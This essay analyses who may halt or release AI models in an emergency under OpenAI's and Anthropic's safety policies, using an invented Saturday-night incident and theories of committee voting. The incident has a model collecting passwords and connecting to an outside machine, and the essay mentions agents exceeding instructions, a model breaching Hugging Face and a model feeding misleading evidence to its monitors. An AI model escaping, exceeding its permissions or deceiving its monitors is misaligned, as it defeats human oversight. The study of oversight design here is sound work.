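# Emergency decisions by one officer in AI company oversight bodies, and the case for committee review

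## Who oversees safety inside an AI company, and what deciding alone means

Companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, test new models for dangerous abilities before release and sometimes during training. The tests might measure how much a model helps a novice who wants to make a biological weapon, or check whether it can break into a well-defended network without human guidance. Someone then has to judge from the results whether the model is safe enough to train further, use inside the company or sell, and the companies have divided that judgment among several people and bodies. An oversight body is a committee, board or trust that reviews an AI company's safety decisions, whether it can overrule them or only advise.

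Committees are slow because their members have other work, live in different places and need time to read. A model that has started to misbehave may do its damage within the hour, so a company might want one person, such as the committee's chair, to be able to decide alone in an emergency. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's main safety policy sets out such a power for a chair in detail. Both companies do let one or two people make the final decision, and OpenAI also has a faster procedure for its internal committee. These arrangements are not emergency powers, though they are easily mistaken for them.

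An invented case helps to distinguish them. A company's engineers already use a new model to write code on forty internal servers, and the company plans to release it to customers at 9 a.m. on Monday. At 11 p.m. on a Saturday in December, San Francisco time, a monitoring program raises an alert that one copy of the model has collected passwords and opened a connection to a machine outside the company. The logs are equally consistent with an escape and with a test that an engineer set up carelessly on Friday and forgot. Under the company's rules, a five-member safety committee decides whether a model stays in use. The chair and one colleague live in San Francisco, two members are in London, where it is 7 a.m. on Sunday, and the fifth is in Singapore, where it is 3 p.m. The earliest all five can have read the logs and joined a call is 8 a.m. on Sunday in San Francisco, nine hours after the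 alert.

### The layers a decision passes through

Technical staff form the first layer of oversight, and their role is to advise. Under OpenAI's main safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), they record test results in a Capabilities Report and planned protections in a Safeguards Report. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Experts there draft the report, and colleagues then look for weaknesses in it. The higher layers depend heavily on what these people chose to test and write down. Outsiders can also find it hard to tell who these people are. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, recounts a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, and OpenAI's reply that the team remains.

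Staff also have a modest power to contain incidents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document written to meet legal requirements, describes response teams that investigate safety incidents and contain them if necessary. In the invented company, an on-call engineer could disconnect the one suspicious server from the network at 11:05 on the Saturday night. The committee decides whether the model should keep running on the other thirty-nine servers, because that is a judgment about the model itself.

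The next step is review by an internal group, where a company has one. OpenAI's is the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of senior staff from different parts of the company. It reads the reports, assesses how dangerous the model's abilities are and whether the protections suffice, and makes a non-binding recommendation. The company's leadership appoints the chair and appoints members for one-year terms. Anthropic's procedure has no standing committee at this step, so the Risk Report and the staff's criticisms of it go straight to the top of the company.

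At OpenAI, the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. The company calls this role OpenAI Leadership. At Anthropic, the chief executive shares the decision with the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the staff member responsible for carrying out the Responsible Scaling Policy. One or two people can already decide quickly at any hour, so an emergency power might save time mostly when a decision would otherwise wait for a larger body with real authority, and such bodies sit one level above these officers.

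That layer is the board of directors or one of its committees, and its characteristic power is to reverse decisions. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can review the leadership's decisions and demand information, and the Board can reverse a decision or order a different course. The SSC has four members and is chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. According to *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025), the committee can halt the release of a system it finds unsafe. OpenAI's written policy is out of date on this point, because it dates from April 2025 and the company restructured that October. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a critical review of how OpenAI has kept to the terms of the restructuring, the SSC is now a committee of the nonprofit's board, can require protective measures up to halting a release, and has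 only part-time members. In August 2026, the company was revising the policy, as reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

Ordinarily, Anthropic's chief executive and the RSO decide, then promptly tell the board and send it the report. The same information goes to the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body outside the ordinary chain of command. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, an early description of the trust, explains that trustees without a financial interest in the company elect a majority of its board. That power is strong but too slow to use in an emergency. The trust can also call for an outside review of a Risk Report. The board and the trust must both approve in one case, when the company's argument for going ahead rests largely on marginal risk, the claim that its own models add little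 to the dangers other companies' models already pose.

Outside experts may examine the work at several of these points. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations would evaluate its models and monitoring from inside the company. Anthropic asks its outside reviewers to publish their comments on a Risk Report. These reviewers inform the people who decide and, in Anthropic's case, the public.

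The layer matters because a chair who acts for a committee can hardly have more authority than the committee has. If the chair of the SAG acted alone at 11:20 p.m., the chief executive would only receive a recommendation nine hours early. The chair of a body that can halt a release could halt one alone if the rules allowed it.

### Deciding together and deciding alone

Collegial review requires several members to see the evidence, discuss it, and vote or reach consensus. Suppose the chair in the invented case texts each of the four other members at midnight, asking "probably a false alarm, all right to leave it running?", and gets four thumbs up. The members have voted, in a sense, but the decision still rests on one person's judgment, because only the chair has looked at the logs and no member has heard another's doubts.

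Unilateral emergency power exists when the rules assign a decision to a committee but let one officer make it alone in an emergency. An on-call engineer who unplugs a server is not using this power, because containment is already part of the engineer's job. A chief executive who always holds the final decision is not using it either, even when making that decision in an emergency.

### Four arrangements that look alike

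*A chair settles a divided committee.* On the 8 a.m. call on Sunday, the member in Singapore cannot connect and the other four split two against two, so under the rules the chair's view prevails. One person's vote has decided the result, but everyone on the call has read the logs and the chair has heard the opposing case. The company has also waited more than nine hours, because a tie-breaking vote saves time only when the committee is deadlocked. OpenAI's provision that the SAG's chair makes any final decisions the group needs seems closest to this arrangement, although its wording could be read more broadly.

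*A chair acts before the committee meets.* At 11:20 p.m. the chair reads the alert, looks at the logs for ten minutes and orders the model off all forty servers. The other members learn of it when they wake up or check their messages. Of the four arrangements, only this one is unilateral emergency power. If the model really was escaping, the order came about eight and a half hours before the committee could have given it. If the cause was Friday's forgotten test, one tired person has misread an ambiguous log, the engineers have lost a night's work, and the Monday launch may be in doubt for no reason. The committee can still approve the order afterwards, which is called ratification.

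*An executive overrides the committee.* The committee meets at 8 a.m. and votes four to one to take the model out of use. At 10 a.m. the chief executive, who has promised the model to customers for Monday, orders the engineers to switch it back on. Again one person has decided, but this decision saves no time and goes against a judgment the committee had already reached. In a variant, the chief executive gives an order at 11:20 on Saturday night and never asks the committee. To an engineer receiving it, the order would look just like the chair's, but it rests on the standing powers of the chief executive's office, so the committee has nothing to ratify unless some further rule requires it. OpenAI allows this by letting its leadership decide without the SAG, so that the group cannot hold up a decision by failing to make a recommendation. Because the SAG only advises, a chief executive who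 goes against it is, strictly speaking, turning down advice, and the word "override" fits better where the committee had the right to decide.

*A fast-track gives the committee less time to decide.* The chair calls an urgent session for 1 a.m. in San Francisco, which is 9 a.m. in London and 5 p.m. in Singapore. Three of the five members join, read two pages of extracts from the logs, argue for twenty minutes and vote by 1:30, two and a half hours after the alert. The decision is still collective, though based on less reading. OpenAI has a procedure like this for the SAG, to be used in the rare case that a risk of severe harm develops rapidly. How far a fast-track differs from one person deciding depends on the quorum, the smallest number of members who can act for the whole committee. If a company set the quorum at one, its fast-track would be a unilateral emergency power.

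These arrangements can also work in sequence. If the chair stops the model at 11:20 p.m. and the urgent session takes over at 1 a.m., the decision rests with one person for less than two hours.

### Stopping, releasing and the provisional halt

So far, the person acting alone has mostly been switching something off. A stop decision pauses or withdraws the training, internal use or release of a model. A release decision lets any of these go ahead, so the term covers more than product launches.

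In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic made decisions to stop at different stages, including training and release. OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models in September, after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions. A week later, it held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, as Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) described in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported that the delay was for six weeks, and Amodei left room to extend it in January. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from 1 September, addresses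 the conditions for deciding on a release. The company had concluded that Astra met the highest level of cyber capability in its policy and so needed stronger safeguards.

In the invented case, taking the model off the forty servers is a stop decision, and confirming the Monday launch is a release decision. Switching the model back on at Sunday lunchtime is also a release decision, because somebody has to judge from evidence that the model is safe to run, as before a launch, even though it may feel like a return to normal. Putting a different, unreviewed version of the model on the servers at midnight so that the engineers can keep working would be a release decision too, made under time pressure, although everyone involved might call it part of the emergency response.

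If nobody decides anything, a model already in use keeps running, so for nine hours the committee's absence has the same effect as a decision to release it. But if Monday's launch needs the committee's approval and the committee has not met, the launch does not go ahead.

A provisional halt is a stop decision that holds only until a committee has reviewed it. The chair's order at 11:20 p.m. is a provisional halt if a rule sends it to the committee at 8 a.m. to confirm or lift. If the committee ratifies the order, it becomes the committee's own decision. Without such a rule, the same order is an ordinary stop decision by one person, and it lasts until someone with the authority to undo it does so. A provisional approval is harder to imagine, because the committee cannot undo what has already happened by the time it meets, such as customers using the model or the model sending passwords to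 an outside machine.

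## What company rules let one person decide

Appendix B of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) allows the chief executive to order a suspect model out of use without asking anyone. On the plainest reading, the chair of the SAG, the internal group that reviews risk reports, can only advise it. Anthropic's policy gives the same decision to two people. Neither company's main safety policy covers what happens when nobody can reach the people who decide.

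### What the chair of OpenAI's group can settle

OpenAI describes the chair's power in one sentence: "The SAG Chair makes any final decisions needed for the SAG." This could mean that the chair breaks a deadlock after the members have argued, or that the chair decides whenever the group needs to decide and hasn't, for instance because three members are unavailable. Appendix B sets no quorum or voting rule and doesn't require the chair to hear the members first, so a determined chair could defend the broader reading.

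On either reading, the chair, like the group, can only recommend whether to launch a model. The chair's final say matters more on the few questions the SAG decides itself. The SAG approves the threat models, which are the company's accounts of how a given ability could lead to mass harm. It decides whether a worrying test result calls for a "deep dive", a slower investigation that may bring in outside experts or laboratory studies. It also makes the final decision when it is unclear whether the framework applies to a model.

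That last power, to decide whether the framework covers a deployment, can amount to a release decision by one person. OpenAI applies the framework to any new or updated deployment that has a plausible chance of reaching a dangerous level of ability not already addressed in an existing Safeguards Report. This includes every frontier model meant for outside customers, and even a minor update if it brings an unexpectedly large gain in ability. Suppose that at midnight the engineers want to replace the suspect model on their forty servers with a lightly retrained version. People could disagree about whether the framework covers the new version. If the chair alone rules that it doesn't, nobody has to write a Capabilities Report on it, and the swap can go ahead.

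The chair's position is also not very secure. OpenAI Leadership (the chief executive or a stand-in) appoints the chair and expects the role to rotate. Unlike ordinary members, the chair has no fixed term, and Appendix B offers no protection against removal. Rotation keeps one person from becoming entrenched, but it also means that a chair who recommends against a launch may depend on the person who wants it for both the current job and the next appointment.

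### The override belongs to the chief executive

OpenAI's chief executive can make the final decision without hearing from the SAG first. OpenAI says this explicitly, adding that the group cannot "filibuster", meaning block a vote by prolonging debate.

The chief executive may use this clause at any time, not only in emergencies, when waiting for a committee does the most harm. It can be used to approve a release as well as to stop one, and the chief executive need not take the decision back to the SAG afterwards. The only check within the framework is the Board, which may reverse the decision.

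The chair has no comparable power. The chief executive can stop a model over the chair's objection, but if only the chair wants it stopped, it keeps running unless the Board steps in. A company that copied Appendix B to give its committee's chair an emergency power would instead give that power to the chief executive and make the chair an adviser.

The SAG's chair could hold this authority if the chief executive designated the chair as OpenAI Leadership. OpenAI places no conditions on whom the chief executive may designate, or for how long. A chief executive about to board a twelve-hour flight could designate the chair until landing, and during the flight the chair could halt or release a model on the chief executive's authority. This would be a quick fix for the problem of an unreachable executive, but an odd one, because the person giving the independent advice would also be free to ignore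 it. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI has ever done this.

OpenAI commits to halt further development of a model that reaches the "Critical" level in any of the framework's three tracked categories of dangerous ability (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) until it has specified safeguards good enough for that level. An automatic halt could in principle take effect faster than any officer could act, but this one depends on a determination that the model has reached the level, which the framework describes as a holistic judgment on all the evidence. The SAG makes that determination and recommends what to do. Leadership takes the final decision, so the chief executive has the last say here too.

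The SAG must also try to recommend actions that are as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while still reducing the risk of severe harm. This instruction is sensible for a launch planned over weeks. But in the first half hour of an incident, when nobody yet knows which server matters, there may be no targeted option, and a chair who follows it closely might hesitate to recommend switching everything off.

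### The fast-track

The fast-track is the only part of Appendix B written for emergencies. As an example of a trigger, OpenAI gives a change in its understanding of a model's safety that calls for an urgent response. The company can then ask the SAG to process the report urgently, and the chair "should also coordinate with OpenAI Leadership for immediate reaction as needed".

The first half speeds up the group's work without changing its role, but it sets no deadline in hours or days. It also depends on there being a report, and at 11 p.m. on a Saturday the group may have only an alert and some logs.

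The second half comes closer to letting somebody act before the group has finished, but its meaning depends largely on the word "coordinate". A chair who coordinates reports the problem, explains how bad it looks and perhaps proposes a remedy. Since Leadership makes all final decisions, the clause most naturally means that Leadership orders the "immediate reaction" and the chair helps. One could argue that a chair who cannot reach Leadership has an implied power to react alone, because the clause would otherwise fail to serve its purpose. But an engineer who obeyed an order based on an implied power would be taking a risk, and the chair who gave it would be taking a larger one. Anyone who wants the chair to have this power should state it explicitly in the rules.

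Appendix B also has no step in which the SAG approves or lifts the emergency measures that Leadership and the chair have already taken. The SAG finishes its urgent review and makes a recommendation as usual, so an emergency order lasts as long as Leadership wants.

### What OpenAI changed after 2023

Most of this wording is older than the 2025 framework. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023, already included the provisions on the chair's final decisions, rotating appointment and duty to coordinate, as well as the clause against filibusters. In both versions, the chief executive held the power rather than the chair. The 2023 version made the chief executive the "default decision-maker on all decisions" and let the Board overrule them.

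The beta contained an example of the fast-track. In it, the company's preparedness team, the staff who test models for catastrophic risks, discovers a much more effective way of prompting a model. Under new projections, the next model will reach the critical level in cybersecurity within six months, once its training finishes. The team calls for a fast-track. The SAG agrees with the evidence, and so does the chief executive. The company stops developing the model until it has adequate protections, and the Board does not overrule the decision.

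So the "rapidly developing" risk in the example was half a year away, and two parties agreed before anything stopped. A procedure designed for a risk that distant does not need a rule for who acts at midnight. It fits the invented case badly, because harm may already be under way when the alert arrives.

A second example in the beta, about a model that turns out to be dangerously persuasive, gives the chair a more active role. The chair accepts the evidence for a higher risk level, which triggers a hold on deployment until protections are in place. The case then goes to Leadership for a final decision. Read literally, the example lets one person's judgment start a provisional halt. It is weak support for a general power, since it involves no emergency and Leadership later confirms the risk level, but it comes closer than any clause in the 2025 version to letting the chair alone stop a deployment.

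The 2023 beta gave the preparedness team the right to request a fast-track. In the 2025 version the request comes from an unspecified "we", so it is unclear who has that right. The change matters more because of the dispute, described by Constantin, over whether the team still exists. Disbanding the team would have removed the only requester named in the beta.

Leadership also used to consult the Board when appointing the SAG's members and chair, but the 2025 text no longer mentions consultation. The chair used to send each case to the Board and Leadership at the same time. This was a modest safeguard for a chair who disagreed with the chief executive, because the Board could reverse the decision and already had the case.

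OpenAI also dropped its safety drills. The beta had the SAG call for them at least once a year, to practise the company's default responses to fast-moving emergencies and to test whether those responses would hold up against "the pressures of our business or our culture". According to the change log of the 2025 version, OpenAI had deprioritised the drills in favour of continuous red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Red-teaming can reveal that a safeguard fails, but it is much less likely to reveal that the chair can't reach the chief executive out of hours.

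### The promised revision, and a thirty-minute rule

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework, after one of its unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. There had also been early signs that another model, Astra, might have reached the critical level in cybersecurity. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), models were by then approaching or reaching thresholds that the company had mostly imagined in 2023.

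The revision does not seem to have appeared yet. OpenAI rated Astra as Critical on 1 September under the existing framework and linked to the April 2025 update. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still "working on a framework" to codify its newer practices. The company's safety news page, *Safety*, has posts from 7 October to 9 November, including a new version of the document on how its models should behave, but no new Preparedness Framework. OpenAI wrote a separate governance framework in May for legal purposes, but stated there that it would go on using both frameworks. Appendix B is therefore the best guide to who decides at OpenAI, though the company is rewriting the document that contains it.

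In the meantime, OpenAI has adopted an operating practice that is more useful in a Saturday-night emergency than anything in Appendix B. The August announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), describes it. Automated monitors watch what a model does and pass suspicious activity to more thorough automated investigators. The company aims to issue an alert within thirty minutes of when concerning activity surfaces. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't determine conclusively within thirty minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

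In the invented case, the logs are equally consistent with an escape and a forgotten test. Staff following this practice could not conclusively clear the alert, so they would have to pause the activity by 11:30 p.m., eight and a half hours before the committee would meet. Nobody would need to wake the chief executive or decide which explanation was more likely, because doubt alone would require a pause.

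As of August, however, OpenAI required this monitoring only for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and evaluations, and only when these involved tools and a model at least as capable as one called Sol. For Astra, it extended the requirement to all use with tools. The requirement would not have covered a model of Sol's level that was only writing code for engineers, like the one in the invented case. The pause also applies to the flagged activity, not necessarily to every copy of the model.

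It is also not a power of one officer. Three teams receive the page, and OpenAI did not specify whose view prevails if the security team wants to pause and the research team is sure that the alarm is false. In the announcement, OpenAI also did not specify who may restart the activity, although every pause requires a decision about whether to end it. Internal instructions may well fill these gaps, but OpenAI has publicly described when its staff should stop something in much more detail than who gives the order.

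The older text may also prevent one person from acting alone. For models at the "High" level and above, OpenAI requires on-call staff around the clock to respond to security incidents, and calls for more than one person to approve changes to critical infrastructure. It does not specify whether cutting off a model counts as such a change. If so, the engineer on call would need a colleague's approval, even at night.

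### Anthropic's two signatures

Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July, the chief executive and the RSO jointly make the "ultimate determination" on whether a Risk Report's assessment is adequate and on the resulting plans for development or deployment.

Requiring two signatures is a real check on a release. The RSO has a separate duty to approve relevant development and deployment decisions, which suggests that an RSO who refuses can hold up a launch. But the same requirement may make it harder to stop a model. If stopping a model counts as one of the plans that the two decide together, either of them can delay it by disagreeing or being unavailable. The policy has no rule for resolving a disagreement between them and, unlike OpenAI's, no provision for the chief executive to designate somebody else.

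It has no emergency procedure or fast-track either. The decisions it describes follow the periodic Risk Reports. Its shortest deadline for analysing a model gives the company thirty days to publish after it determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed in public. Anthropic clearly expects people to make decisions between reports, since the next report must explain certain decisions to use a model internally and consider whether they still look reasonable. The document does not cover how anyone should make such a decision within the hour.

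In April, Anthropic (2026) explained that version 3.1 of its policy had clarified the company's freedom to pause development whenever it sees fit, even where the policy does not require a pause. No one therefore has to prove that a threshold has been crossed before stopping. But the policy gives this freedom to "we", the company, so an engineer who sees an alert cannot tell from the policy whether the RSO alone may order a stop or whether the chief executive must agree. When Anthropic paused the release of advanced models in November, the chief executive announced it. That is consistent with the policy but does not show whether the RSO could have ordered the pause alone.

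### The power to interpret

The RSO's duties do include one broad power that the officer holds alone, "making judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". Every policy needs someone to make these calls, but they matter more than usual in this one because many of its terms are matters of degree, and Anthropic now relies on arguments about risk where earlier versions had fixed lists of required safeguards.

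The most consequential of them governs the exception for marginal risk, an argument based on comparison with other companies' models. A Risk Report needs approval from the Board and the LTBT only if that argument "plays a major role" in the decision to go ahead.

Someone has to judge what counts as a major role. Suppose a report gives two arguments for release, that the safeguards would stop most misuse and that a rival already sells a model with the same abilities. Two people decide if the RSO regards the second argument as supporting evidence, but two further bodies must also agree if the RSO regards it as essential. The policy does not assign this judgment to anyone, so it seems to fall under the RSO's general power to interpret. The RSO, one of the two people whose decision might need approval, could therefore determine whether it does.

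An RSO could not do this in secret for long. The Board and the trust see every approved report and could object that the company had skipped a step. Staff can report suspected breaches of the policy, and a complaint about the RSO must reach at least one member of the Board. However, these checks all happen after the decision, and a model already released to customers is harder to withdraw than a report.

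OpenAI handles the same argument differently. It may lower its safeguards after another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable protections, but only if it judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announces the change publicly and remains more protective than the other developer. These conditions limit what OpenAI may decide, but Leadership still makes the decision. Anthropic's exception instead brings in more people and leaves them free to judge the case. When that exception applies, it is a greater obstacle than OpenAI's conditions for a chief executive who wants to act quickly.

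Anthropic lets a single officer demand more scrutiny in one case. The company must get an outside review when a Risk Report has "significant" redactions and covers a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could automate the company's own research. Any one of the RSO, the chief executive, the Board or the trust can judge the redactions significant, so neither the chief executive nor the RSO can block the review by disagreeing with the other. The review would be too slow for an emergency, since the company asks reviewers to comment within thirty days. Still, it fits a pattern in which one person can call for caution, but permission to proceed takes two people and sometimes two bodies as well.

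Anthropic also recommends that any company whose AI can automate research have controls to stop insiders, explicitly including the chief executive, from getting around the internal rules on using it. These controls would probably need to be strong. Anthropic does not promise to meet its industry-wide recommendations regardless of what its competitors do. The same concern applies to any emergency power, because the access that lets one trusted person shut down a model within minutes may also let that person misuse it, unless the company uses technical controls to separate the ability to shut down the model from the ability to use it.

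### Who can rewrite the rules

An officer who lacks a power might get it by changing the policy, so the rules for amending it matter too. At OpenAI, the SAG reviews proposed changes to the framework and makes a recommendation. Under the ordinary process, OpenAI Leadership then makes the final decision, even on rules that define its own authority, though the Board can reverse it. A chief executive could use this process to give the SAG's chair a proper emergency power, or to withdraw it a week later.

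At Anthropic, the chief executive and the RSO propose changes, and the Board approves them in consultation with the trust. The company must publish a new version by the day it takes effect. That makes it harder for the two officers to give themselves new powers during a crisis.

Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. The 29 April version let the trust call for outside reviews and approve the choice of reviewers, so the company has been willing to move authority away from its executives. None of the changes it logged from April to July concerns emergencies.

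### A body with a written procedure for urgent cases

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has an Oversight Board with a more explicit procedure for urgent cases. The board reviews Meta's decisions to remove or keep individual posts, not the safety of AI models, though software makes many of those decisions automatically. Normally a panel of members drafts a decision and the full board votes on it. If a case is urgent, a majority of the co-chairs can admit it for expedited review, and a panel then decides it within thirty days without a vote of the full board.

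The board first decided cases this way on 19 December 2023, when it ruled on two cases from the war between Israel and Hamas that it had announced twelve days earlier. One was an Instagram video of the aftermath of a strike near Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza, which Meta's automated systems had removed. The other was a Facebook video of a woman pleading with her kidnappers on 7 October. Meta had restored both videos with warning screens before the panel ruled. The panel overturned the original removals and accepted the warning screens, but it disagreed with Meta's decision not to recommend the restored videos to users.

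Twelve days would be far too slow for a model that is copying passwords, but the division of labour is more useful than the speed. Meta could correct itself at once, and several people still examined the result, including the part that Meta had got wrong the second time. The board saved time by skipping its last and largest vote, without needing to let one co-chair decide the case.

### The rules side by side

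Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and xAI have their own policies on the most serious risks from AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates such models, compared policies of this kind in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The common elements include commitments to halt development under certain conditions and mechanisms for accountability inside and outside the company. A commitment to halt does not by itself establish who may give the order. METR cautions that each policy is distinct, so the rules at OpenAI and Anthropic do not show who may give that order at other companies.

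The table lists the powers described above, including those that belong to more than one person. The last column shows what the published rules don't specify.

| Who | What they may decide | When | Who can reverse it | Where the rules are silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chair of OpenAI's SAG | Final decisions needed for the group, mostly recommendations, but also whether a model is covered | Any time; in a fast-track the chair also coordinates with Leadership | Leadership can reject a recommendation; the Board can reverse decisions | Quorum; any duty to consult members; any power to halt a model alone |
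| OpenAI's chief executive, or a person the chief executive designates | All final decisions, to stop or to release, with or without the SAG | Any time; no emergency needed | The Board | Who stands in if the chief executive has designated nobody; any later approval by the SAG |
| OpenAI's safety, security and research teams | Pausing a flagged activity | When they cannot rule out a real violation within 30 minutes of the page | Not specified | Which team prevails; who may restart the activity |
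| Anthropic's chief executive and RSO, together | Whether a Risk Report is adequate, and the plans that follow from it | Any time; the Board and the LTBT must also approve if marginal risk plays a major role | No reversal clause in the policy | Disagreement or absence; whether either may order a stop alone |
| Anthropic's RSO, alone | What the policy means and how it applies | Any time | No specific clause; the Board can approve a change to the policy | Who judges whether marginal risk plays a major role |
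| Anthropic's RSO or chief executive, either one alone | That a report's redactions are significant, which makes outside review compulsory for a highly capable model | When the company publishes a Risk Report | No reversal clause in the policy | Whether the model must wait for the review |
| Co-chairs and a panel of Meta's Oversight Board | The co-chairs admit an urgent case by majority; the panel decides it | Within 30 days | The ruling on the post binds Meta unless carrying it out would break the law | The procedure covers posts, so it has no rule for stopping an AI model |

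## Speed against accuracy: when one decider does better than a committee

A company that let the chair of its safety committee decide alone in an emergency would save hours, but the chair would probably be wrong more often than the committee. Political writers have argued about this tradeoff for centuries, mostly when writing about governments. The best-known case for a single decider is Alexander Hamilton's *The Federalist 70* (1788), which he wrote to persuade New Yorkers that one person should hold the new American presidency.

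### Hamilton's case for one person

Hamilton's opponents wanted the president to share power with an equal, as Rome's two consuls did, or to need the consent of a council. Hamilton answered that "decision, activity, secrecy, and dispatch" come more easily to one person than to a group, and that each added person makes them harder to achieve.

Speed is the hardest of these advantages to deny. In the hypothetical Saturday-night case, the chair can act more than eight hours before the full committee. The best reply is that a company can speed up the committee instead of bypassing it. An urgent session of three members would cut the chair's lead to about two hours. Those two hours matter a great deal if the model is copying passwords, but hardly at all if the committee is deciding whether to launch on Monday. Speed is therefore a much better reason to let one person stop a model than to let one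 person release it.

Secrecy, which Hamilton mentions but doesn't develop, is probably the weakest argument for a single decider. It matters somewhat more in an AI incident, because a model that has collected passwords might be able to read the committee's messages about the incident. But five people can usually keep a secret overnight, and a chair who acts in secret can also hide a mistake.

Hamilton writes far more about responsibility. He argues that when several people hold a power together, each can blame the others, and the public never learns who was at fault. His example is New York, where the governor shared the power of appointment with a council. After some scandalous appointments, the governor blamed the council and the council blamed the governor's nominations. Five members of a safety committee could blame one another in the same way after a bad release. A company can solve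 much of this problem by recording each member's vote and reasons. Clear blame can also bias a chair who decides alone toward leaving a model running, because everyone will soon know if the chair stopped a harmless model, but people may not find out for months if the chair left a dangerous one running.

Committees can also deadlock. Hamilton thought that two equal officers might block each other "in the most critical emergencies of the state", and that people often resist a plan merely because they had no part in making it. Anthropic's two-signature rule can deadlock in the same way. But a company could resolve deadlock without handing the decision to one person, for example by treating a tied vote as a vote to halt.

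Hamilton favored a single decider only for some kinds of decisions. In a legislature, he wrote, quick decisions do more harm than good, and disagreement makes members more careful and restrains the majority. Deciding whether to release a model resembles lawmaking because there is usually time to argue and the result is hard to undo. Cutting off a model in the first hour of an incident looks more like conducting a war, which was Hamilton's main example of work for a single executive.

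### What a chair loses by acting alone

A chair who has spent twenty years in network security may see a break-in where a biologist would recognise a badly configured laboratory test. Other members can catch such mistakes if they don't make them too. Colleagues who trained in the same field and rely on the same monitoring software often make the same mistakes, so a committee's value depends on how much its members' blind spots overlap.

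The chair also loses the other members' knowledge. The chair can phone an expert without giving the expert a vote, and at 11:10 p.m. a call to the engineer who set up Friday's test might settle the whole question. But the chair has to know that there was a test and who ran it, and people often don't know which facts they are missing.

An employer can also pressure one person more easily than five, especially where, as at OpenAI, the chief executive appoints the chair. Hamilton again has a good reply, that a small council is more dangerous than one person because a clever leader can unite six or twelve people behind a bad plan, while the public watches a lone officer closely. Members of an internal committee also all depend on the same employer. Even so, a chief executive would have to win over three of the five instead of one, and any of them might object in writing. Since the pressure usually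 favours release, it is a strong reason not to let a chair release a model alone, but a much weaker reason not to let a chair stop one.

A slower danger is that the chair and members get used to emergency decisions. A chair whose first emergency order turns out well may more readily call the next problem an emergency, and members who repeatedly learn of decisions after they are made may stop reading the logs. The usual answer is to make the power expire quickly and require a review. That helps only if the members examine the case afresh, and committees can also get used to approving whatever comes before them.

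### How much five judgements are worth

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out how much accuracy a group can gain by voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the modern form of his result, which applies to a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Each member has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and the members are independent, meaning that whether one is right doesn't affect the chance that another is. Under these conditions a majority is right more often than a single member, and its accuracy rises towards certainty as the group grows.

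Suppose that five committee members judge independently, are each right 80% of the time, and decide by majority vote. All five are right 32.77% of the time (0.8⁵), exactly four 40.96% of the time, and exactly three 20.48% of the time. Adding these gives the committee an accuracy of 94.2%. It errs about one time in seventeen, compared with one time in five for a single member.

Independence is the doubtful assumption. A secret ballot prevents members from copying each other, but it doesn't make them independent in Condorcet's sense. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, members share evidence, concepts and working conditions, so anything that misleads one of them tends to mislead the others. In the invented case, all five members read the same logs, so if the monitoring program recorded the wrong destination for the model's connection, they would all make the same mistake, even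 if they read carefully.

In a simple model, all five members share the chair's judgement, right or wrong, in half of cases and judge independently in the other half. The committee is then right in 80% of the first group and 94.2% of the second, an average of 87.1%. Its gain over the chair is about seven percentage points, down from about fourteen when members always judge independently.

Voting can also make a decision less accurate. If misleading evidence leaves each of five independent members with only a 40% chance of being right about a particular kind of incident, a majority of them will be right just 32% of the time, and the company would do better to ask one member. People are seldom that bad at a whole class of questions, but an AI model that tries to hide what it is doing could produce such evidence.

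Discussion lets members combine what they know, though it also lets one member's error spread. In *Deliberation and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2024) modelled discussion before a vote and concluded that it generally helps. Discussion corrects three failures of silent voting: counting widely known evidence more than once, giving well-informed and badly informed members equal weight, and missing conclusions that follow only from two people's evidence together. In the invented case, one member might know that an engineer planned a test on Friday, and another that the test had no permission to connect to outside machines. Neither fact is strong evidence alone, but together they make a forgotten test less likely. Dietrich and Spiekermann also found four kinds of case in which discussion makes the majority less accurate.

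### Which errors a voting rule allows

Condorcet's theorem treats all errors as equal, but leaving an escaping model on the network and switching off a harmless one are very different errors. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, studied the two kinds separately. In their model, a group accepts a project if at least a set number of members approve. Raising that number makes the group less likely to accept any given project, good or bad. It then accepts fewer bad projects but rejects more good ones, so changing the number cannot reduce both kinds of error at once.

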